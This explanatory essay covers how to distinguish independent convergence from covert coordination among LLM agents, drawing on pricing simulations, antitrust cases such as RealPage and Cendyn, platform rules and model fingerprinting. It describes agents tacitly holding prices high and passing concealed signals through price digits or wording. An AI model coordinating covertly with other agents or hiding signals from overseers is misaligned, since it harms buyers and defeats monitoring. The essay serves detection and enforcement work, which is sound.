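# How to tell independent convergence from covert coordination among AI agents

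## Why agents that never talk can act alike

Agents built on large language models now set prices, compare products and place orders. Agents that serve unconnected people often act alike. They may do so independently, because they run on the same model or read the same news. Or they may be coordinating, which they can do without sending any message that an outsider could read. The difference matters to a competition authority examining a market where no seller undercuts the others, and to a platform deciding whether to remove a cluster of accounts.

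Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated a market in which four sellers of similar goods each left pricing to an agent. The agents could not exchange messages, and their instructions asked for long-run profit without mentioning coordination. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply. If every seller chose the price that earned it most in a single round, given what the others charged, all four would charge 1.33. A single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05. When all four agents ran Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, they settled within 10 to 15 rounds on a shared price between 1.75 and 2.25 and stayed there.

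Suppose twenty people each ask their own shopping agent for a good fitness watch from a shop that offers eight. Fifteen of the agents recommend the same one.

Here, an agent is a language model inside software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop: the model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool such as a web browser, and the result comes back as new input. The prompt is the text the model receives, both its standing instructions and any data the software adds, such as last week's prices. The operator is the person or firm that deploys and instructs the agent. Agents that run the same model are copies, even if their prompts differ and their operators have never heard of each other.

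### Six explanations

The simplest explanation is that the agents received the same news or face the same costs. Four sellers may raise their prices because a shared supplier raised its own, or twenty shopping agents may favor a watch because they all read the same positive review. If so, the sellers' prices should fall again when the supplier's price does, and a shopping agent that cannot open the review site should not favor the watch. Large numbers of agents can move together in this way. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which one insurer lowers its price slightly and a whole population of consumer agents, each acting alone, switches to it at once.

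Agents may also act alike because they share a model or a prompt. In Lee's experiment, every agent running Google's Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude agent at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model, before any of them had seen a rival's price. Four unconnected sellers who bought Gemini-based tools would therefore post identical prices far above the monopoly level on their first day. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, which a competent cartel would not have chosen because each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

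Shopping agents have similar habits. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave models a page of eight products in shuffled positions with a generic request. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. GPT-4.1 also strongly favoured products in the first column. Forty-five per cent is well short of fifteen in twenty, but agents that all see the same unshuffled page could agree more often. If shared habits explain the agreement, each agent would make the same choice alone, and its choice would change if its operator switched to another model.

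Agents can also act alike because each one considers what the others will choose. When they cannot communicate, they tend to choose a focal point, which is an option that stands out. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example: two players each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Just 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often match by choosing 1, 50 or 100. Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models and found that they often coordinate as well as people or better, but do badly when the option that stands out depends on numerical common sense or subtle cultural knowledge.

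A model may give a salient answer because it expects others to choose it, or because it would have given that answer anyway. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by asking the same open questions, such as naming a city, under three schemes that rewarded any valid answer, matching another player, or differing from another player. Agreement rose when matching was rewarded and fell when differing was rewarded, so part of it was strategic. For the four sellers, a focal point would probably be a round price such as 2.00, and they gain if they all choose it. The twenty shoppers gain nothing from agreeing, so focal points are a poor explanation of their case unless their instructions reward a match, for instance with a group discount.

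Agents can adjust to one another if they can see what the others did, even if they can't predict what strangers will do. Lee's agents saw a table of everyone's prices over the last 20 rounds. In rounds 2 to 30, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their price about half the time after a rival newly undercut them. How much the agents can see makes a large difference. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could hold prices above the competitive level when they set a price every period from raw histories that included rivals' prices. Agents that only occasionally issued a spread of prices, based on summaries of their own profits, drifted towards competitive pricing when they faced agents of the same type. If mutual adjustment explains the four sellers' behaviour, the others should respond when one is forced to cut its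 price, and hiding rivals' prices should weaken the pattern.

Shopping agents that never talk can adjust to one another only through something they share, such as a sales ranking or a common notes file, and they may well use it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents with separate tasks had access to a common store. In 213 of the 215 test worlds where a listing had shown an agent another agent's entry, an agent went on to read an entry by another agent, although nobody had presented the store as shared. If the twenty shopping agents adjusted to one another in this way, those that chose late should agree more than those that chose early.

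Concealed signals are messages hidden in ordinary output, such as a turn of phrase, the last digit of a price or the timing of a bid. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents running GPT-4o played repeated two-player games and developed the kind of simple signalling that such collusion would need. If agents are using concealed signals, some commercially pointless detail should predict what the other agents do next. If the sellers are signalling in the second decimal, the marketplace could break the arrangement by rounding all prices to the nearest ten cents. If the shoppers are signalling in the wording of their recommendations, agents that never see the wording would not join in.

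Finally, the agents may have one hidden operator. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 human owners. A single operator running all four sellers would change their prices together whatever the market did, and one running the fifteen shoppers would have them recommend the watch even on a page where it was plainly the worse buy.

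These explanations combine in Lee's markets, where prices started high because the models tend to open high. Prices then fell as the agents watched and followed one another. After round 30 they mostly held steady, because by then Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

### The counterfactual criterion

An investigator can sort most cases by asking whether an agent would have done the same if the others had been absent or had chosen at random. If so, the similarity is organic convergence. Otherwise, the agent's behaviour depends on the others, and they may be coordinating.

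The right version of the question depends on the case. A shopper still has the same task if the other nineteen are removed, but a seller whose three rivals are removed becomes a monopolist. Under Lee's demand formula, a lone seller would do best by charging about 1.80, so an investigator who reran a pricing agent without rivals could see a high price and wrongly conclude that the rivals had not mattered. For sellers, the sound comparison keeps three rivals in the market and draws their prices at random.

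Coordination between agents requires that one agent's behaviour depend on the other's, but this dependence does not establish coordination. Suppose a seller cuts its price to match a rival. It would not have made that cut at that moment if the rival's price had been random, so its behaviour depends on the rival, but matching a rival's price cut is how sellers compete. With prices, we therefore also have to ask whether the agent is taking the immediate profit available to it or giving it up.

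In Lee's figures, when three sellers hold their price at 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth's profit per round rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08. A seller that competes for its own profit round by round takes that gain. Bichler and colleagues point out that a language model agent may forgo it because it expects the cut to lower the rival's prices later. This restraint makes sense only given how the others will react, and it is the behavior to look for, whether or not the law calls it an agreement. A single matching cut is still ambiguous, because it could be ordinary competition, but a seller that reliably matches every cut also makes cutting pointless for everyone else. The prices that follow are better evidence. Lee notes that some earlier pricing algorithms learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

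Two of the six explanations need an adapted form of the criterion. With focal points, an agent never learns what the others actually chose, so the investigator has to vary what the agent expects or what a match is worth to it, as Ballestero and colleagues did. With a hidden operator, each agent would follow its instructions whether or not the others existed, so the criterion would classify them all as independent. The investigator has to apply the criterion to the operator instead, by asking whether anyone would have written the instruction for one agent alone.

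### Why observation alone often cannot decide

Usually the investigator has records of what the agents did and no way to rerun the event. Let A and B stand for the actions of two agents, and Z for everything that influences both. If there is no link between the agents, then

P(A,B|Z) = P(A|Z) P(B|Z).

If you already know Z, learning what one agent did doesn't help you predict what the other did. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and it holds only given Z. An investigator who has not recorded Z sees an average over its values, in which the two agents can look closely linked.

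Suppose a review site praises a certain watch on half of all days, and two shopping agents that never interact each recommend the watch with probability 0.9 on those days and 0.1 on other days. Over the year, each agent recommends it half the time. If their recommendations were statistically independent, both would recommend it on 25% of days. Instead, both recommend it on 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41% of days. When one agent recommends the watch, the other does too 82% of the time.

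Now suppose there is no review site. The first agent flips a coin each day. The second copies the first with probability 0.64 and otherwise flips its own coin. Both recommend the watch on 0.5 × (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5) = 41% of days, and every other combination of choices is also exactly as likely as it was with the review site. The investigator therefore cannot tell copying from a shared review site using these paired choices, however many days of data are available. With twenty agents, the appearance of a link is even stronger. Twenty agents that merely read the same site produce fifteen or more recommendations for the watch on 49% of days, compared with about 2% for twenty independent coin flips.

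The unrecorded Z can be something nobody would think to write down. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four separate calls to a model whether to take part in an activity that, ideally, a third of them would join. The prompt also contained a long random number as an irrelevant identifier. When all four calls to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol received the same identifier, 91% of groups were unanimous, against 19% for independent choices at the same average rate. The model tended to join when the number fell in the lowest third of the possible range, in effect using the identifier to make its random choice. Without any identifier, unanimity was 39%, close to the 33% that independence would give, so the identical wording of the prompts did not explain the high unanimity for this model. Anyone who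 had logged the four answers but not the identifier would have seen what looked like strong evidence of a link between the calls.

Social scientists studied this problem long before it arose with AI agents. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) starts from a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey's example inspired him. They might also both jump because they are thrill-seekers, which is why they became friends, or because the bridge is collapsing.

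Suppose Ian and Joey are friends, and people who like thrills tend to befriend each other, but no survey has recorded who likes thrills. Their friendship is evidence that they share this trait. Joey's past behaviour is therefore evidence about Ian's traits as well as his own, and Ian's traits affect what Ian does next. As a result, Joey's past behaviour will predict Ian's future behaviour even if Joey has no influence on him, and adjusting for Ian's own past behaviour does not remove the connection. To separate influence from shared traits, researchers must measure either the traits that drive the behaviour or those that drive the friendships, or make strong assumptions about the form of the process.

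Some researchers had hoped to use one-sided friendships to distinguish influence from shared traits. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, making the correlation stronger in that direction. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400-person networks in which people had a hidden trait but did not influence each other. In about 77% of the runs, the correlation was still stronger in the direction that influence predicts. Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In a second simulation, people only copied their neighbours, yet their choices became correlated with a trait that had no effect on those choices.

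For AI agents, whatever led the investigator to group them together corresponds to friendship. If an investigator picks out four sellers because they use the same pricing vendor, that tie is already a reason to expect their agents to share a model and perhaps a prompt.

The result is a little less bleak than it sounds, because timing carries information that fixed traits cannot supply. In *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012) tested only whether fixed traits could explain the data without any influence, rather than measuring how strong the influence was. Suppose we watch two agents over four rounds and select the cases in which each departs from its usual action exactly once, in round two or round three. A fixed trait can make both agents prone to depart, but it cannot determine which of the two rounds they depart in. Without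 a link between the agents, departures in the same round should be exactly as common as departures in different rounds, however many hidden traits they share.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan built a family of such tests and ran them on both kinds of simulation from Shalizi and Thomas. In the network with hidden similarity and no influence, one test counted 1,499 cases of movement in step and 1,493 in opposite order among 400,000 samples. These counts are nearly equal, so they give no evidence of a link. In the copying network, the same test overwhelmingly rejected fixed traits as the explanation.

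The tests have two weaknesses that matter for pricing agents. First, a changing outside event aligns the timing of actions just as influence does. Ver Steeg and Galstyan found that fixed traits plus influence of any strength could not explain the pattern of smoking among friends in a long-running American health study, and they suggested that changes in smoking laws were the missing cause. For the four sellers, a positive test would rule out "same model, same prompt" as the full explanation, but it would not rule out a change in costs. Second, the tests assume that each actor follows the same rule throughout. Lee's Gemini agents changed their price in half of rounds 2 to 30 but in only 8% of later rounds, and two copies that start changing prices less often on the same schedule could look linked when they are not. The shoppers have only one recommendation each, so there is no sequence to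 test.

### What differs when the actors are AI agents

Shalizi and Thomas remark that nobody can push Joey off the bridge to see whether Ian jumps, let alone do it repeatedly. An operator can run roughly that kind of experiment on an AI agent by starting the same agent a thousand times and replacing its rivals' prices with random ones. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue for such experiments because different mechanisms often produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent that helps a copy of itself out of concern for the group should keep helping when the copy's reward conflicts with its own, whereas an agent that helps only because their goals coincide should stop.

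A rerun is informative only if it reproduces the agent that acted. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases shifted markedly between products, and it favored the top row of the page instead of the bottom. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors must examine how an operator has deployed an agent, as well as its model and prompt. Outsiders often don't have access to any of this information.

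Agents are also harder to judge than people. Two people may share a preference, but two copies of a model share every parameter, so a statistician may have no variation between them to use. Ballestero and colleagues found that all 16 models they tested agreed with their own copies more often than people agreed with each other, even when nothing rewarded a match. Pairs of different models showed the same tendency, but more weakly. Striking agreement is therefore much weaker evidence of a link among agents than among people, and using models from different vendors does not guarantee independence.

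Showing that two agents are copies does not rule out coordination. Their similarity could explain why they act alike independently, but it also makes tacit coordination easier. Perrault and Wilder note that sufficiently similar agents may need little communication to cooperate, since each can predict the other well enough without it.

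## What antitrust law and platform rules require to be shown

Showing that one agent's behaviour depends on another's does not prove that anyone broke a rule. American courts require proof that competing firms agreed. European courts can find a violation without an agreement, but they require more than matching conduct. Social media platforms mostly look at whether someone has hidden who is behind a group of accounts. A contract or a payment record may therefore be better evidence than an experiment showing that one agent would have acted differently without the other.

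### Parallel prices in American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A firm acting alone cannot violate it, however high its price. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may each keep their price up because each expects the other to match any cut. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Brooke Group* (1993) that it is not in itself unlawful. The usual justification comes from the law professor Donald Turner, who argued in 1962 that a firm with few rivals has to consider their reactions to price sensibly, so a court could stop conscious parallelism only by ordering firms to behave irrationally or by regulating their prices.

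Cartels rarely leave a signed agreement, so plaintiffs usually start from parallel conduct and add "plus factors", facts that fit an agreement better than they fit independent decisions. In *Musical Instruments* (2015), a case about guitar makers that had all restricted the prices shops could advertise, the plaintiffs offered six, including a common motive, actions against each maker's own interest, and attendance at the same trade association meetings. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found them insufficient. A large retailer had pressed each maker separately for the policy, and this common cause explained why their policies were similar.

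Some plus factors carry little weight in a market with few sellers. Another appeals court observed in *Flat Glass* (2004) that a motive to collude and action against self-interest largely restate that the sellers depend on one another. If a seller in Lee's market passed up the immediate gain from undercutting, an economist looking for coordination would take it seriously, but a court could regard it as what any patient seller with three rivals would do. Courts give far more weight to evidence that the sellers communicated.

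*Matsushita* (1986) sets the standard for getting a case to trial. American television makers accused their Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to sell at a loss and drive them out. The Supreme Court doubted that firms would bear such losses for so long in the hope of an uncertain reward. It held that a plaintiff relying on ambiguous evidence must offer something that tends to exclude the possibility of independent action. The plaintiff need not rule out every innocent explanation, but evidence that fits lawful conduct equally well is not enough. In the language of probability, evidence E helps only if

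P(E | agreement) > P(E | independent action).

Courts do not calculate these quantities, but the inequality explains why some data can never help a plaintiff. In the earlier example of the two shopping agents, a shared review site and copying can produce the same paired recommendations equally often. When they do, those pairs cannot help show that one agent copied the other, however many the plaintiff collects.

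*Twombly* (2007) applies earlier, when the plaintiff files the complaint. Telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and that alleging parallel conduct and merely asserting a conspiracy is not enough. The companies were former regional monopolies, and each might have had its own reasons to stay in its territory. Applying the test this early is a problem for anyone suing over AI agents, because the defendants usually hold the prompts, logs and model versions that could reveal an agreement, and plaintiffs generally cannot demand them until the court has allowed the complaint to proceed. A public authority can compel documents before it sues.

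### Concerted practices in Europe

European Union law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has described these practices as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their rivals do or will probably do, but they may not make direct or indirect contact that reveals their intentions or influences a rival's conduct.

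In *Wood Pulp II* (1993), the European Court of Justice held that, without proof of contact, parallel conduct proves coordination only if coordination is the one plausible explanation. The European Commission had condemned some forty pulp producers, partly because they announced similar prices each quarter at nearly the same time. Economic experts appointed by the Court found another plausible explanation. Papermakers wanted early notice of prices because pulp was a large part of their costs, and news spread quickly through common agents and customers. The Court annulled the finding that the producers had coordinated their announced prices.

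In *Eturas* (2016), the contact ran through E-TURAS, a booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies shared to sell holidays. Its administrator sent them a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts and then built the cap into the software. Agencies had to take extra steps to give larger discounts. The Court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it publicly objected, reported the cap to the authorities or produced other evidence against the presumption, such as a record of consistently giving larger discounts. But sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

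When an agent handles a firm's messages, it should be easier to prove that a message was read, because the operator's logs may record exactly what entered the agent's prompt. The logs would not prove that a human knew about the message. *Eturas* did not have to decide whether a firm counts as aware of a notice that only its software has read.

### Shared pricing software

The nearest precedent for the four sellers is a group of competitors that buy pricing advice from the same company. RealPage is the largest American supplier of rent-pricing software to apartment landlords. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products used landlords' confidential data, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, to recommend rents to competing landlords. The government sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers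 as defendants. It alleged two kinds of unlawful agreement, one to share sensitive information and one to use software that aligned prices. To support the second allegation, it cited "guardrails", rules that overrode the software's pricing model in ways that tended to push rents up. It also alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage ran for its users.

The legal dispute centred on the software's data and design, though economists have also tried to measure how far such software raised rents. The settlement bars RealPage, with narrow exceptions, from using competitors' nonpublic data to generate recommendations. It may train models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must be symmetrical, and each landlord must choose its own. A monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage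 paid no damages to the government and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fortune (2025). The court approved the settlement in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

Renters had brought their own class action against RealPage and about 50 landlords. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let their main claim proceed, in large part because each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that its rivals were doing the same. The case ended in October 2026, when the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and court orders, though not damages for their residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). A jury was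 due to hear the District's case in March 2027, but the judge has withdrawn that date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). The renters' case therefore ended without a trial on the central question of whether landlords who use such software have agreed with one another.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, a case about Las Vegas Strip hotels that licensed the same software to recommend room rates. The plaintiffs cited Cendyn's marketing claim that hotels accepted 90% of its recommendations. They did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. Their remaining case rested on separate licences followed by higher prices. The court held that the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels,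 even if each hotel knew that its rivals used the software. It compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. The hotels may all then charge extra for a late check-out, but each has as much reason to compete as before.

The hotels had adopted the software one by one between 2004 and about 2014, which also makes a joint plan less likely. The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025, according to Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*, although the American Antitrust Institute, a group that favours stronger enforcement, had urged it to. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The Ninth Circuit judges wrote that their analysis might change if a vendor shared confidential information among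 its customers. They also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it hands binding pricing decisions to a third party. That question matters more for agents than it did for the hotels, because a seller who hires a vendor's agent to post prices directly has done more than take advice.

California made such claims easier to bring with AB 325, which took effect in January 2026 and amends the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust law. The statute, *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any methodology used by two or more persons that uses competitor data to recommend or influence a price. The data need not be confidential, so the definition, read literally, could cover a language model that four sellers each rent and supply with one another's public prices. However, using such a tool is unlawful only as part of an agreement or where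 someone coerces another firm into adopting the recommended price. Earlier drafts, which CalMatters reproduces in *AB 325* (2025), went further. One would have banned pricing algorithms trained on competitors' nonpublic data, even without an agreement.

The new pleading standard applies to every conspiracy claim under the Cartwright Act, whether or not an algorithm is involved. A complaint must still make an agreement plausible, but it need not allege facts tending to exclude independent action. That requirement comes from *Matsushita*, which concerned evidence at a later stage, and some federal courts had begun to apply it to complaints. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, expects the change to make conspiracy easier to plead from parallel conduct. A plaintiff who has four matching price series but no access to the sellers' logs could then get far enough in the case to obtain the logs, but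 would still have to prove the agreement.

### The authorities on AI agents in 2026

The American government's position on shared software is stricter than the Ninth Circuit's. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), federal agencies have argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm to set their starting prices, even if their final prices differ. In the agencies' view, a vendor's proposal of joint action can be an invitation, which a firm accepts by signing up. That theory still requires someone to make the invitation, so it hardly applies to four agents that settle on a high price without anyone proposing it.

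British and French authorities have addressed agents more directly. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its views on algorithmic collusion in March 2026. According to the law firm Bristows, the first two risks the CMA identified are "classic" collusion and "hub and spoke" collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, reports that the CMA has also raised the risk of collusion between agents whose human operators never explicitly agreed to it. In its consumer law guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. Businesses therefore cannot use the excuse that the software acted alone, but the guidance does not settle which conduct by the software is illegal.

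In July 2026 the French competition authority published an opinion on the sector, which it summarises in *AI agents*. Companies and institutions it consulted had warned of algorithmic collusion, and it thought this could happen in online shopping if agents began to negotiate prices. It recommended fully enforcing existing rules before writing new ones. Stephenson Harwood, a law firm, reported in 2026 that the European Commission was conducting several investigations into algorithmic pricing but had not yet issued an infringement decision on the subject. In March the CMA opened a case on hotel chains that share a data analytics platform.

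### The four sellers

If each seller chose its pricing tool independently and the agents saw only public prices, *Cendyn* is the closest precedent and the sellers would probably win in an American court. In Europe they would cite *Wood Pulp II* and offer their shared model as another plausible explanation for their similar prices. Lee's results would help them, since copies of one model opened at identical prices without any contact. The later prices are harder to explain by the shared model alone, but European law allows each seller to watch its rivals and adapt.

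Small changes in the facts would reverse the likely result. If the vendor fed each seller's private sales figures into the other three agents, the case would resemble *RealPage*. If the vendor told all four sellers that its tool would no longer price below 2.00, and they kept using it, the case would resemble *Eturas*. An investigator should therefore obtain the vendor's contracts, marketing materials and records of its data flows before spending much on simulations.

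Concealed signals between agents would be the hardest case. In Europe, a firm can be liable for what an employee arranges with a competitor even if its managers didn't know, and a court might treat an AI agent the same way. An American court would have to decide whether two pieces of software can reach an agreement on behalf of firms that never intended one.

### Whether tacit coordination by algorithms should be unlawful

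The economist Joseph Harrington argued in 2018 that the law does not cover pricing algorithms that learn by themselves to punish price cuts. Buyers then pay as much as they would under a cartel, but no manager has agreed to anything. He thought courts look for communication because they cannot observe the understanding in managers' heads. But an investigator can examine an algorithm's pricing rule by feeding it different prices and recording its responses. Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, such as rewarding rivals for high prices and punishing them for low ones.

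The law professor Louis Kaplow had made a broader case in 2013 that did not rely on algorithms. He argued that a rule based on communication may spare the firms that coordinate most easily, because they have the least need to talk. His objection applies with some force to copies of one model, which can often predict one another.

Defenders of the agreement requirement doubt that anyone could obey a ban on tacit collusion. Richard Posner had argued as a young professor that antitrust law should reach tacit collusion. As a judge in 2015, he ruled for mobile phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages, and wrote that tacit collusion is not illegal. If it were, he asked, how would a seller in a market where conditions favour high prices know what it was allowed to charge? In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested a simpler test, which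 was replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect competitors' confidential plans and set everyone's prices, neither may software, but software may watch public prices for one employer if Bob may.

The two sides disagree most about whether anyone can define a forbidden pricing rule that spares ordinary competition. Harrington's proposal partly answers Turner's old objection, because a court could order a firm to remove a punishment strategy without telling it what to charge. But a ban on responding to rivals would also outlaw matching their price cuts. A narrower ban on punishment would miss some of what Lee observed, since prices stayed high even after the agents had mostly stopped responding to undercutting. Language model agents are also harder to certify than a fixed formula, because their behaviour can change with the prompt and the model version. The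 case for extending the law is stronger for algorithms than for people, but nobody has yet written a rule that clearly fits these agents. How much imprecision is tolerable depends on how much harm is done by condemning innocent sellers.

### What platforms prohibit

Platforms face a different problem, because people routinely act together on social media and usually have the right to. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". In 2018 its head of cybersecurity policy, Nathaniel Gleicher, said it meant groups that "work together to mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". Meta's later reports narrowed this to coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal, in which fake accounts are central to the operation. Meta can remove such a network even if its posts are true.

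Other platforms make similar distinctions. TikTok prohibits covert influence operations, in which networks of accounts work together to mislead people or the platform's systems while trying to sway public discussion. X, formerly Twitter, prohibits using multiple or fake accounts to make an opinion look more popular than it is, but its rules have expressly allowed people to coordinate in support of a cause. Spam rules are a partial exception, because posting duplicate material in bulk can break them no matter who is responsible.

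Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign paid hundreds of people in California $2,500 a month to promote him to their friends and on their own social media accounts. Many posted, word for word, text the campaign had supplied. Twitter suspended about 70 accounts under its policy on platform manipulation and spam. The policy covered paying others to amplify a message artificially, even if each person used only one account.

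These were mostly real people using their own accounts, so they do not fit Meta's narrower definition. They come closer to the 2018 wording if they hid that posting was their job. Unpaid supporters who pasted the same slogan would have produced much the same data. The identical text gave Twitter a reason to look, but the campaign's staff differed from volunteers in being paid, which no measure of similarity can detect.

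The same reasoning applies to accounts that openly belong to AI agents. Reid and colleagues' figures for Moltbook imply almost 90 agents per owner. The agents there don't pretend to be human, but an owner could still mislead readers by presenting ninety agents as speaking for ninety different people.

### The twenty shoppers

Antitrust law barely applies to the fifteen matching recommendations. The shoppers are customers, not competing sellers, and AB 325 expressly excludes end consumers from its definition of a "person". Platform rules do not apply as long as each agent gives its advice privately to its own user.

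Consumer law fits this case better. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) stated that consumer protection law covers such products, and that what businesses tell customers about them must not mislead or omit key information. If the watch's maker had secretly paid for a recommendation, that would be a problem whether it came from one agent or fifteen. If all fifteen agents chose the watch because they share a model that tends to favor it, their matching choices would break no rule, though the recommendation might still be bad advice.

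Platform rules would apply if the agents also posted reviews. Fifteen genuine customers are allowed to let their agents praise the same watch, even in nearly identical words, as long as they do not flood the site. The investigator would have to find out whether those customers exist, whether they authorised the reviews, and whether the maker of the watch paid for them or wrote the agents' instructions.

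## Measuring how often independent copies agree

The fifteen matching recommendations suggest a link between the shoppers only if twenty unconnected agents would seldom produce them. To judge that, an investigator needs a null model, a precise description of what the data would look like without coordination. A good null model starts from baseline agreement, meaning how often agents of this kind make the same choice when each acts alone. If the null model instead assumed that unconnected agents spread their choices evenly over the eight watches, each watch would get about one recommendation in eight, and fifteen out of twenty would be almost impossible. Language models do not choose evenly, so that assumption would make almost any group of copies look coordinated.

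To measure how often independent copies agree, the investigator establishes which model each agent runs, then reruns that model alone with the prompt and inputs the agent probably had. The investigator records how often the model chooses each option and calculates how much agreement those frequencies would produce in a group of twenty independent agents.

### Identifying the model

The operator's records are the best source, since they should show the model version, the prompt and the settings. If the operator refuses to share them, or rents the agent from a vendor that does not disclose its model, the investigator can try fingerprinting, which identifies a model by patterns in its answers.

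*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell". Parikh put 96 such requests to 94 models, usually eight times each, and counted how often each model gave each answer. He then identified an unknown model by finding which of the 94 was most likely to give its answers. Much of the accuracy comes from unusual habits. Lavender is the most common answer for a smell, but a model that says "petrichor" instead tends to say it again. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for a random guess, and one answer to each of the 96 questions raised this to 98.4%.

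Small error rates add up across a group. At 92.5% accuracy per agent, and if the errors are independent, an investigator would identify all four sellers' models correctly 73% of the time, but all twenty shoppers' models only 21% of the time. An operator's instructions can also make a model harder to identify. When Parikh told fourteen of the models that they were "Ava, a friendly assistant", accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points, though asking 31 questions four times each brought it back to 91%. A real shopping agent may have pages of instructions and may decline to discuss smells. The method also always picks one of the 94 models, so it misidentifies any agent that runs a different one.

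Checking a model's claimed identity is easier than identifying an unknown model's family. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, compared 165 models' answers, in four languages, to requests such as naming a random number. At the threshold where the test rejected genuine models as often as it accepted impostors, both error rates were 7.3%. Assigning models to the correct family worked only 59.5% of the time. Published error rates can also be too optimistic. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a fingerprint that worked perfectly on the models used to develop it. On models held back for a final test, it could score only half of the cases, and it detected only half of the related pairs among the cases it scored.

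Operators are usually right about which model they are using. Parikh tested 96 endpoints, the connections through which hosting companies offer openly available models, and 92 matched the advertised model. One of the other four was advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but served Google's Gemma 4.

### Rerunning the model alone

The rerun should reproduce everything the agent saw except the influence of the other agents. If the other nineteen shoppers had already changed the bestseller ranking on the shop's page, the investigator needs to use the ranking from before they arrived to keep their influence out of the baseline.

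Each run should be a fresh conversation with its own random seed, the number that initializes the random sampling of the model's words. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable pattern linking one model's errors on different questions when each answer was sampled independently. A pattern did appear when all the questions in one pass shared a seed or the same worked examples. A thousand reruns with a common seed may therefore provide much less information than a thousand independent runs.

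The order of the options matters too. Allouah and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left of eight otherwise identical products about 37% of the time. When Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options in multiple-choice coordination questions, gpt-oss-120B often wrote a long rationale and then took the first option. Choices made this way look random across shuffled lists, but twenty agents that all see the same list would converge on one product.

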